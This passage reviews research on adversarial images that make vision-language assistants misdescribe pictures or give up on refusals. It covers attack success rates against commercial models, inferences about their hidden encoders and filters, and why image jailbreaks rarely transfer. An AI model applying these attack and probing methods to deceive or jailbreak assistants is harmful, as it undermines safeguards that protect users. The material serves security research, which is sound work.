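Zhang and colleagues tested their Grounding-Driven Attack, which concentrates the alteration on the regions a caption mentions, against three commercial assistants. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong caption counted as a success. For this test they used three CLIP surrogates, with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels, and varied the input at random during the search.

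| Assistant | Attack-Bard | Caption-distance attack | VT-Attack | Grounding-Driven Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 52.0% | 64.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.9% | 45.6% | 58.5% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 59.0% | 63.7% | 81.7% |

With one surrogate and no random variation, the same attack had fooled LLaVA, whose encoder matched the surrogate, 55.4% of the time. The two set-ups are too different to compare directly, but the attack evidently can work on a commercial assistant with an unknown encoder. As in the captioning tests on open assistants, there is no success rate for unaltered pictures, so the attack probably did not cause all of these successes.

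A third team, Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), dropped the fixed limit on pixel changes. In *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, they argue that an altered picture transfers better if it still looks like a natural photograph, because the surrogate and victim models both learned from natural photographs and should respond similarly to them. Their attack, PSI, adds noise to the original picture, then restores it with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step. While restoring the picture, PSI pushes its features toward the target.

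Yao and colleagues report one rate based on the 0.3 similarity rule and another that leaves out answers mentioning something like an "unnatural overlay", because that would alert the user.

| Assistant | M-Attack | M-Attack, no warning | PSI | PSI, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.8% | 54.5% | 78.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 64.3% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Grok-4 | 77.9% | 70.0% | 81.4% | 75.0% |
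| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.4% | 9.8% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| BLIP-2 with a FARE encoder | 53.2% | 49.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |

The last row shows an open assistant that uses the hardened version of CLIP that had stopped every targeted attack within its training budget of 4/255. The assistant failed more than half the time against the much larger changes in this study, far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

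### How the gap between Claude and GPT depends on the surrogate

In a 2025 test, M-Attack succeeded 66 percentage points more often against GPT-4o than against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reader might conclude that OpenAI's assistants use an encoder similar to CLIP and Anthropic's do not, especially since OpenAI made CLIP.

Two results count against this reading of the gap. With the same attack in 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 45 points easier to fool than GPT-6 Astra. The gap had reversed within about a year and a half, so it can't be a lasting property of either company's design. Its size also depends on which public encoders the attacker picks. While choosing surrogates for M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues ran the attack on four pairs of encoders, with the same patch size within each pair, and showed the images to the same three assistants.

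| Surrogate pair | Patch size | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o minus Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two DINOv2 models | 14 | 91% | 5% | 81% | 86 points |
| two CLIP models | 14 | 94% | 6% | 92% | 88 points |
| two CLIP models | 16 | 96% | 16% | 91% | 80 points |
| two CLIP models | 32 | 79% | 70% | 59% | 9 points |

Claude 3.7 looks almost immune to attacks built on surrogate encoders with 14-pixel patches. When the surrogates use 32-pixel patches, it is nearly as easy to fool as GPT-4o and easier to fool than Gemini. An earlier experiment by Li and colleagues suggested the same pattern. Against Claude 3.5, M-Attack succeeded on 26% of pictures with all three of its surrogates and on 3% without ViT-B/32. Removing ViT-B/32 lowered its success rate against GPT-4o by only four percentage points.

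UnivIntruder also fits the pattern. It used a CLIP ViT-B/32 as its only surrogate and fooled Claude-3.5 Sonnet more often than it fooled GPT-4o. Li and colleagues found the opposite order when they tested assistants of the same generation.

### A related encoder

If GPT-4o used a public CLIP model or a fine-tuned version of one, adversarial images made on that public model should succeed clearly more often than images made on other models. When VT-Attack targeted LLaVA, its success rate was 46% with the surrogate that matched LLaVA's encoder and 28% with the next best surrogate.

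The results so far show no such pattern for GPT-4o. The DINOv2 pair, trained without captions, came within five points of the best CLIP pair. In Li and colleagues' test, leaving out the LAION-trained model lowered the attack success rate the most, from 95% to 66%, while leaving out OpenAI's ViT-B/32 or ViT-B/16 lowered it by 4 and 10 points. If GPT-4o contained one of these two small CLIP models, leaving that model out would more likely have caused the largest drop. GPT-4o could still contain a larger OpenAI model, such as ViT-L/14, which was not among these surrogates.

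The near-total failure of the 2023 attack is further evidence against the simplest kind of reuse. The attack's images, each made using one public CLIP model, fooled UniDiffuser, which contains CLIP ViT-B/32, about 90% of the time at half the budget. Against the six commercial assistants of 2026, images made using any of three such CLIP models succeeded no more than 5% of the time. An assistant that relied mainly on one of those three encoders for image information, as UniDiffuser does, would probably have been fooled more often. But LLaVA also resisted this attack, so a low success rate doesn't exclude reuse in an assistant built like LLaVA.

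The success rates on GPT-4o (91%, 94% and 96%) are all too close to the maximum to show whether some surrogates work better on it than others. A fairer test would use one surrogate at a time and a small budget, so that only a surrogate closely related to GPT-4o's encoder is likely to succeed.

### A separate encoder that works alike

Images made on some encoders work better against Claude 3.5 and 3.7 than images made on others, and patch size explains the difference at least as well as shared weights. Zhao and colleagues measured how well images made on one public encoder carried over to the features of others, averaging by patch size. Images made on encoders with 32-pixel patches reached 0.49 to 0.58 on the other encoder with that patch size and did equally well on encoders with 16-pixel patches. Images made on encoders with 16-pixel patches reached only 0.32 to 0.36 on the encoders with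 32-pixel patches, and images made on encoders with 14-pixel patches reached 0.26 to 0.35.

An assistant whose encoder uses coarse patches should therefore behave as Claude 3.7 did. OpenAI trained one of the two public encoders with 32-pixel patches, and the OpenCLIP project trained the other on LAION-2B. The two share no weights, so the pattern could arise even if Anthropic used neither.

The surrogate test used these two encoders together, so it can't show whether Claude 3.7 contains one of them or merely has an encoder with a similar grid. Running the attack on each encoder alone would help. If Claude 3.7 contained one of them, the attack using that encoder should work much better than the attack using the other, whereas if it only had a similar grid, both should work about equally well.

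The GPT-6 results are also consistent with an encoder that resembles the public ones without sharing their weights. Adding DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B to the four CLIP surrogates raised the success rate by 13 points on GPT-6 Astra, 14 on GPT-6.1 Sol and 7 on GPT-6 Luna. The gain could come from using surrogates trained in more varied ways, which would help against any encoder that differs from CLIP. It could also come from OpenAI's encoder being closer to DINOv2 or InternVL3-1B than to CLIP. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

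### Resizing

A commercial assistant may shrink, enlarge or cut up a picture before passing it to its encoder. Li and colleagues used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, smaller than most photographs people upload. Enlarging such a picture spreads a pattern fitted to a 14-pixel grid across several of the target model's patches, and shrinking it blurs the pattern. A coarser pattern should survive both better, so resizing could explain why attacks built with 32-pixel patches work better on Claude, even if the encoders are not similar.

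Compression, another common processing step, seems to matter little for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 but more for Gemini 2.5. When Zhao and colleagues saved the altered pictures as ordinary JPEG files, M-Attack-V2's success rate went from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o, from 67% to 68% on Claude 3.7 and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5.

If the resizing explanation is correct, the most effective patch size should change when a researcher repeats the test with larger original images that the company's software rescales by a different factor. The two explanations based on the encoder don't predict this change. An open assistant would be a useful control, since its resizing rules are public and the researcher can switch them off.

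### Cautious answers

An assistant might notice the planted content and not report it, or report it with a warning. The 2025 tests give little sign that this protected Claude. Li and colleagues found that vague answers made up 11% to 29% of the failures of three earlier attacks on Claude 3.5, 6% to 21% on GPT-4o and 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0. Hedging did not help much once the planted content was detailed enough to name. M-Attack fooled Gemini, which hedged by far the most, 78% of the time.

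Under M-Attack, about a quarter of the GPT-5 answers that Yao and colleagues counted as successes also mentioned something artificial in the picture, compared with about a tenth for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4. The looser rule counted those GPT-5 answers as successes even though the model had detected the alteration.

A researcher could test this explanation by replacing the request for a description with a question that has few possible answers, such as which of four objects the picture contains. If a model's caution accounts for its low rate, the rate should rise sharply when the model can't hedge. The rate should stay low if the altered features never reach the language model.

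### A filter on incoming pictures

A company could also reject suspicious pictures or clean them before they reach the model. Bard's 5% rejection rate shows that refusals occur. Under the similarity rule, a refusal counts as a failed attack, just as a correct description does, because it does not resemble a description of the target. Only a separate count of refusals would reveal a filter that rejects pictures.

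A filter that silently cleans pictures would be harder to spot, because a company using one would look, from outside, just like a company whose encoder had nothing in common with the surrogates. Zhao and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and has a diffusion model restore it. A mild setting cut M-Attack-V2's success rate to 72% on GPT-4o, 20% on Claude 3.7 and 56% on Gemini 2.5. A strong setting, which comes close to redrawing the picture, cut it to between 6% and 8% on all three.

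Claude 3.7 can't have had a strong filter of this kind, because 70% of the images made with patches of 32 pixels got through. GPT-6 resists every surrogate set in the tests to some degree, so it may have a cleaning step. A cleaner that removes changes of 16/255 also tends to remove fine texture and small print from ordinary pictures, so a researcher could look for one by checking whether GPT-6 is worse than GPT-5 at recognizing such detail.

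### Budgets, judges and the same attack run twice

The open-model studies mostly used budgets from 2/255 to 8/255, while nearly all the headline success rates for commercial assistants come from 16/255. The commercial results are very different at smaller budgets. The table gives the success rates that Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues measured for their own attacks at three budgets.

| Assistant | Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
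|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | M-Attack | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | M-Attack | 1% | 5% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2 | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | M-Attack-V2 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

Grok 4.7 has an unusually high attack success rate at 4/255, the smallest budget. If any of these assistants contains a close relative of a public CLIP model, this rate makes Grok the most likely candidate, though it may be easier to fool in general.

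People can sometimes see changes of 16/255. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, participants looking for altered pictures correctly identified 42% of those made by M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, while mislabelling 2% and 7% of the untouched ones, respectively. PSI has no pixel budget. Yao and colleagues compare it with the other attacks by LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference. PSI scored 0.192 and M-Attack 0.209, so the two altered the pictures by visually similar amounts.

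The rules for success differ as well. A caption that mentions both the original dog and the planted cake can pass the 0.3 similarity rule because it shares a subject with the target, but Zhang and colleagues' judge may reject it because it still describes the dog. This may be why M-Attack at 8/255 has a higher targeted success rate on GPT-4o (82%) than the Grounding-Driven Attack has for merely wrong captions (80.0%), although making an assistant report chosen content should be harder. The two studies also used different photographs.

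The same attack on the same assistant can yield very different success rates. Yao and colleagues ran M-Attack on GPT-5 at 16/255 and got 73.8%. Zhao and colleagues ran it at three levels of reasoning effort and got 98%, 96% and 93%. Both teams used GPT-4o as the judge and a threshold of 0.3. Yao and colleagues took their target pictures from MS-COCO and asked for a 30-word description, while Zhao and colleagues took theirs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Companies also update their models without notice, so the two teams may have tested different versions of GPT-5.

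The attack's success also depends on the original picture. M-Attack-V2 fooled Claude 3.7 with 83% of altered chest X-rays and 73% of altered aerial photographs, compared with 67% of everyday pictures. A plain grey X-ray has less content of its own to compete with the target.

Repeated measurements within a single paper can also differ. *Pushing the Frontier* reports a 76% success rate for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna at 16/255 in its main comparison and 58% in its test of different budgets, apparently under the same settings. Sampling error on 100 pictures could explain part of the difference, and Luna's answers also vary from one request to the next. A ten-point difference between two assistants in these tables could therefore disappear in a second run.

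## Images optimised through the whole model, where sharing an encoder did not help

The attacks on commercial assistants all tried to make a model misread a picture. Researchers have also tried to use pictures as jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to help with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether such images carry over from one open assistant to another. They optimised each image through complete assistants, from the pixels to the wording of the answer. Almost every image worked only on the assistants it was made on, and sharing a vision encoder made no difference.

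### Assistants built from interchangeable parts

Most of the assistants came from Prismatic, an open family that combines different vision encoders, language models and training recipes. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP together with DINOv2. The language models included Vicuna and versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Schaeffer and colleagues built 18 more assistants by joining six newer language models to each of the three encoder options, for a total of more than 40. Many pairs of assistants share an encoder but not a language model, or the reverse, so the collection is better suited to testing encoder reuse than a handful of assistants that different teams built in different ways.

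Each image had to work for many different requests. The search could give any pixel any value, whereas the other studies only lightly altered photographs. Schaeffer and colleagues tested each image on requests that the search had not used. Claude 3 Opus rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0% to 100%. A score of 15% therefore means an average rating of about 1.6, not that 15% of the answers were harmful. They also tried two automatic classifiers, but dropped them because their results often differed from the researchers' own reading of the answers.

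### Every attacked assistant gave way, alone

Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 of the assistants one at a time. Every attack succeeded within 500 steps of the search, whether or not the language model had received safety training. None of the images transferred to another assistant in this test, even when the two shared an encoder or a language model. The starting picture and the set of requests used in the search made no difference to this result.

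Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images against three ensembles of eight assistants each, and every resulting image worked on all eight members of its ensemble but on no assistant outside it. Making one image for several models at once usually helps it transfer to others, as it did for misread pictures made with surrogate ensembles. The search took about as many steps for eight assistants as for one.

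Sharing an encoder was not enough for this type of attack to transfer, at least with the search that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The results do not show how much encoder reuse contributes to transfer, because success rates were close to zero on both matched and mismatched victims. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable jailbreak images cannot exist, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, claim considerably better transfer than earlier methods achieved.

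Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the search has too many possible images to choose from. A text jailbreak of 20 word-pieces can take roughly 10¹⁰⁰ different forms, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels can take about 10 to the power of two million. The search can therefore find an image that exploits a separate weakness in each of eight assistants rather than one they share. This would explain why eight assistants were no harder to attack than one.

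The size of the search space can't be the whole explanation, however. Under a budget of 8/255, each colour value can still take up to 17 levels, so a 224 by 224 pixel image can be altered in about 10 to the power of 185,000 ways. That is also vastly more than a short text allows, yet images altered within this budget have misled assistants they were not optimised against.

An earlier paper by Niu and colleagues reported jailbreak images that did transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt the result, partly because Niu and colleagues counted any answer that did not open with a standard refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could pass. The earlier paper also gave no success rate without the image. When Schaeffer and colleagues entered one of its published example requests into the first LLaVA without an image, the answer was almost identical to the one presented as evidence of transfer. They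 also found that success rates varied by about 10 points from random sampling alone, while many of the differences in the earlier paper were around 5 points.

### Transfer between near-copies

Schaeffer and colleagues had to use nearly identical assistants to find any transfer. Their four assistants started from the same CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, the same Vicuna language model and the same random projector weights. One was trained on the instruction data of LLaVA-1.5, and the others on that data plus one or two further collections. An image optimised against the first raised the harmfulness scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the first assistant was about 87.5%.

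They also followed a single assistant through its training. An image made after one pass through the training data lost its effect as training went on, although the encoder, language model and data were the same.

| Victim, compared with the attacked assistant | Score without the attack | Score with the transferred image | Share of the attack's effect that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| same start, additional training data | about 15% | 40–60% | a third to three fifths |
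| same start, two further passes through the same data | about 30% | about 40% | about a sixth |
| same start, trained in two stages | not given | no transfer | none |

The last column is the victim's rise in score divided by the attacked assistant's rise, assuming that both had the same score without the attack.

The failure in the last row is the most informative result about encoder reuse. The first LLaVA was trained in two stages, and one-stage training skips the first stage, in which the builder adjusts only the projector. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this stage in effect gives the projector a different starting point. They conclude that how the encoder's output enters the language model is critical to transfer.

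Images made on several near-copies at once transferred much better. Schaeffer and colleagues collected nine assistants that differed in one detail of training. For each one, they made images on one, two or eight of the others. Transfer improved with each increase, and with eight it came close to the maximum score. The exception was again the two-stage assistant, which resisted even the image made on all eight others. An attacker using this method against a closed assistant would need several near-copies of the complete model, including its projector, and a public encoder does not supply those.

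### The same features and a different answer

The training recipes that Schaeffer and colleagues compared adjust the projector and the language model but leave the encoder unchanged. A jailbreak image produces exactly the same features in the one-stage and two-stage assistants if the software prepares the image in the same way for both. The attack's failure to transfer then arises after the encoder. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, cross-encoder transferability is perfect but encoder-to-model transferability fails.

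Attacks on the encoder alone did transfer, fooling assistants with different projectors and language models. Schlarmann and colleagues optimised their images through a whole assistant, and those images also transferred between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. So optimising through the whole model does not always prevent transfer, although it can fit an image to one particular projector.

The more important difference is the attacker's goal. Schlarmann and colleagues counted any loss of caption quality as a success, and a caption can be wrong in many ways. Under VT-Attack, assistants gave different wrong descriptions, and these all counted as successes too. A jailbreak image succeeds on a second model only if the damaged features push its language model in the same direction as the first. Zini and colleagues found it much harder to impose chosen content than to spoil a description, even with full access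 to the victim's encoder.

M-Attack and its successor seem to contradict this, since they made commercial assistants report chosen content at high rates, but their goal was to make one ordinary picture resemble another. Every builder trains the projector to pass on the content of ordinary pictures, so features that represent a cake should lead to the word "cake" in most assistants. Nothing in training makes two projectors treat features alike when no ordinary picture would produce them. If a jailbreak image depends on such features, its effect will depend on how one particular projector happened to be trained. This explanation fits the results from both kinds of attack, although none of the studies tests it directly.

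It also suggests why further training erased the images' effect in the checkpoint test. Later training steps roughly preserve the translation of ordinary pictures, because the training data rewards it, but they can change everything else.

### A theory of which attacks transfer

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish attacks on a model's input, such as the words of a prompt, from attacks on its internal representation, the numbers the model computes from that input partway through. They claim that input attacks, which they call data-space attacks, tend to transfer between models, while representation attacks do not unless the two models arrange their internal numbers in nearly the same way.

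They begin with two networks that compute the same function through different features. A small example shows how this works. Suppose that a picture gives network A two features, 3 and 1, and that A multiplies them by weights of 2 and 1 and adds the results:

A: 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7

Network B stores the same information in another order and with one sign reversed. Its first feature is A's second feature, and its second feature is A's first with a minus sign. Its weights follow the same rearrangement, so they are 1 and −2:

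B: 1 × 1 + (−2) × (−3) = 7

The two networks give the same output for every picture, although a person comparing their features would see different numbers.

If an attacker alters the picture so that A's features become 2 and 0, A's output falls to 4. B's features become 0 and −2, and its output also falls to 4. An input attack always transfers in full here because the two networks produce the same output for any picture.

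A representation attack adds values directly to the features rather than changing the picture. Adding −2 and −1 to A's features turns them into 1 and 0, and A's output falls from 7 to 2. The same addition turns B's features into −1 and −4, but B's output is still (−1) + 8 = 7.

In the general version, a network is f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features and w is the list of weights. A second network has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q cancels, so both networks compute the same function. Adding the same change δ to each network's features shifts the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). These shifts are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which is rarely true of an arbitrary Q.

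Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation or reflection and consider the strongest attack of a given size. The share of its effect that reaches the second network is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Half of the time this is negative, so the attack pushes the second network's output in the opposite direction. With H features, the typical size of the share is about

√( 2 / (πH) )

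For the 4,096 features of many mid-sized language models, the share averages 1.2% in size, and the probability that it exceeds 10% in either direction is below three in a billion. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* describes the effect as falling exponentially with the number of features, but that applies only to the chance of strong transfer. The average falls more slowly, as one over the square root of the number of features.

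The proof assumes that the two networks compute exactly the same function, which separately trained models never do. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks also differ by more than a rotation. The proof shows that an attack on one model's internal representations can fail on another model with identical outputs, but it doesn't show how closely real models match this case.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

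Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. They changed either the pixels or the numbers in one inner layer. The pixel changes worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the ones they were made on, or slightly worse. The inner-layer changes mostly failed on the other classifiers. They worked best at the first layer tested, perhaps because the networks have diverged least by that point.

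For language models, the representation attack inserted 80 learned vectors before the text, which need not correspond to any words. Gupta and colleagues tried this on eight models in three groups, with all the models in a group using vectors of the same length. Vectors learned on one model rarely worked on another. They worked consistently across 13 versions of one Llama 3 model with three billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on three datasets for up to 800 steps.

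The 13 fine-tuned versions had very similar internal vectors. For the same text, the average cosine similarity between two versions was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. A second measure, CKA, compares how similar the inputs are to each other within each model, so rotating the features does not change it. CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions, but among pairs of independent models it ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99. Since the attacks overwhelmingly failed between independent models, a high CKA does not seem to be enough for a representation attack to transfer.

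### Tests on assistants

The same paper covers 16 assistants from the Prismatic family. Gupta and colleagues optimised a text jailbreak on two of them at a time and tried it on the other 14, repeating the test with three random seeds. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the victim, and was higher when the victim's language model belonged to the same family. The victim's vision encoder appeared to make little or no difference, but the assistants received no image, so this is not evidence about encoder reuse. The test shows that text attacks transfer between the language models inside assistants.

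Gupta and colleagues ran a second experiment to find the point where image attacks fail. They fed 100 small pictures to the assistants and compared the assistants' internal vectors at three stages: after the encoder, after the projector, and in the language model's last layer. After the projector, no two assistants had similar vectors. By the last layer, assistants built on the same language model had highly similar vectors again.

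Gupta and colleagues then skipped the encoder and projector and used the language model alone to optimise the vectors the projector would normally output. These vectors did transfer to other assistants. They conclude that the projector prevents image jailbreaks from transferring, which agrees with the failure to transfer between one-stage and two-stage training. The result has limited practical use because someone who uploads a picture to an assistant cannot supply these vectors directly.

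The experiment also seems to conflict with the paper's own rule. According to the abstract, image attacks transfer when the assistants' vectors are aligned after the projector, but no pair had similar vectors when measured at that point. The results are still compatible, because two assistants that started from the same language model can respond alike to the same inserted vectors even though their projectors turn the same picture into different vectors.

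### Whether a picture is an input

Pixels are an input in the ordinary sense, so the proof would imply that pixel attacks transfer between assistants that behave alike, but jailbreak images did not transfer. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by treating text as an assistant's true input and a picture as something closer to a direct change in the language model's internal state. They proposed this after the jailbreak images had failed to transfer, so those failures cannot count as independent evidence for it.

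Whether an adversarial image counts as an input attack or a representation attack depends on which network is considered. The encoder takes the picture as input, so an attack that only needs the encoder to misread the picture is an input attack. The language model receives the picture as vectors produced by a particular projector, so an image that has to steer the language model through those vectors is more like a representation attack. This reading fits both sets of results, since changes to pixels can make many encoders misread a picture, while control over one language model's behaviour stays tied to one projector.

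Projectors may not be the only obstacle to transfer. Rando and colleagues found in 2024 that jailbreak images also failed to transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start instead of attaching a finished encoder. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these models also arrange image information differently from one another, but they did not test this. They list three other ways in which transferable images differ from those of Schaeffer and colleagues: the transferable images may carry visible meaning, aim at generally toxic answers, or aim at one particular output instead of working for every request. They say it is unclear which of these matters most.

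If pixel attacks on encoders are input attacks, their transfer should depend on how similarly two encoders respond to the same picture, so it matters whether separately trained encoders end up alike.

### Do separately trained encoders converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that as models grow and train on more data and more tasks, they will arrive at the same representation of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only shadows of real objects. The paper treats images and texts as such shadows of one world. One reason they give for the prediction is that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few. Another is that a larger model is more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one.

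Huh and colleagues' main evidence about vision comes from 78 models with different designs, training goals and data. For each picture in a collection, they listed the pictures that each model placed nearest to it, then measured how much two models' lists overlapped. Models that did well on a broad set of tasks had more similar lists than models that did badly. They also reported, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia, that better language models agree more closely with vision models.

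Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, re-examined the comparison between vision and language models. The score is the share of the k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. The original test used k = 10 and only 1,024 picture–caption pairs, so two models could share a neighbour because the collection contained nothing closer. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the score for DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement held steady only when k grew with the collection, which tests broad categories rather than fine distinctions.

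This weakens the claim that image and text models converge much more than the claim that vision encoders converge with each other, which is the one that matters for encoder attacks. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Vision encoders therefore agree on a good deal of fine detail, though even the most similar pair disagreed on more than a third of the neighbours.

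### One rotation between two encoders

Nearest-neighbour lists show that two encoders group pictures alike, but not how their features correspond. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, found that the correspondence between image-text encoders is simple. (This is not the Gupta of *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*.) The team compared OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 with a CLIP model of the same design trained on LAION, and CLIP ViT-L/14 with two other image-text encoders, SigLIP and FLAVA.

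The features that two such models gave the same picture had a cosine similarity near zero before any adjustment. Subtracting each model's average feature vector and applying a single rotation (strictly, an orthogonal map, which can also reflect) raised the similarity to between 0.8 and 0.9. The same rotation also aligned the two text encoders, although the researchers had calculated it only from pictures. Photographs from about 10 to 15 pet categories were enough to find it, and a rotation found on pets also worked on a general collection of objects.

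The training method explains why a rotation should be involved. The CLIP loss depends only on the similarities between images and captions within one model, so rotating all the image and text vectors together leaves it unchanged. Two training runs can therefore settle on any rotation of the same arrangement. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues also show that the best possible similarity score between an image x and a caption y is

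log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ] + constant

which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Under certain assumptions about how builders filter their data, models trained on different collections share this ideal score up to a constant. If their image–caption similarities then agree closely enough, a rotation must connect their features.

This is almost the situation in the worked example, where B's features were a rotated copy of A's. Let f and f̃ be two encoders, and suppose that f̃(I) = Q f(I) for every possible picture, including altered ones. Rotations preserve distances, so

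‖ f̃(I + δ) − f̃(I) ‖ = ‖ f(I + δ) − f(I) ‖

If every alteration that moved one encoder's features moved the other's just as far, general transfer would be complete, and it would make no difference whether the victim reused the attacker's encoder.

### Whether similar features mean shared weaknesses

Real encoders fall well short of that. A cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 leaves an angle of 26 to 37 degrees between the rotated vector and the one it should match, which is large enough for an attacker to exploit one encoder without affecting the other. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues also compared summary vectors, whereas most assistants work from patch vectors. Their test collections contain ordinary pictures, such as pets, objects and textures, while an adversarial search looks for alterations that make an encoder respond as it never does to ordinary pictures.

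FARE is the clearest example of an encoder that gives ordinary pictures nearly the same features as CLIP without sharing its weaknesses. Images made with the original CLIP had no visible effect on LLaVA when it used FARE. Because FARE is a hardened encoder, this shows only that two encoders that agree on ordinary pictures may not agree on altered ones.

CLIP ViT-L/14 and SigLIP are a typical pair of encoders, and a single rotation largely aligns their representations of ordinary pictures. Yet when Zhang and colleagues tested VT-Attack images against LLaVA, those made on SigLIP were only about two fifths as effective as those made on CLIP ViT-L/14, after correcting for successes that the attack probably did not cause. By this measure, the two encoders share some weaknesses, but fewer than half.

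No symmetric measure of similarity between two encoders, such as cosine similarity, CKA or nearest-neighbour overlap, could fully predict transfer, because transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. In the grid by Malik and colleagues, images made on the FARE version of LLaVA damaged the CLIP version, but images made on the CLIP version barely affected the FARE version.

A more direct test would calculate the rotation between two encoders' features from ordinary pictures, then apply it to the features of adversarial ones. If the rotated features of an adversarial image made on CLIP still matched SigLIP's features for that image, the two encoders would share the weakness it exploits. If the match failed only for adversarial images, the encoders would represent ordinary pictures similarly but have different weaknesses. The size of the mismatch would also indicate how much of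 an attack on one public encoder should carry over to another, without involving an assistant.
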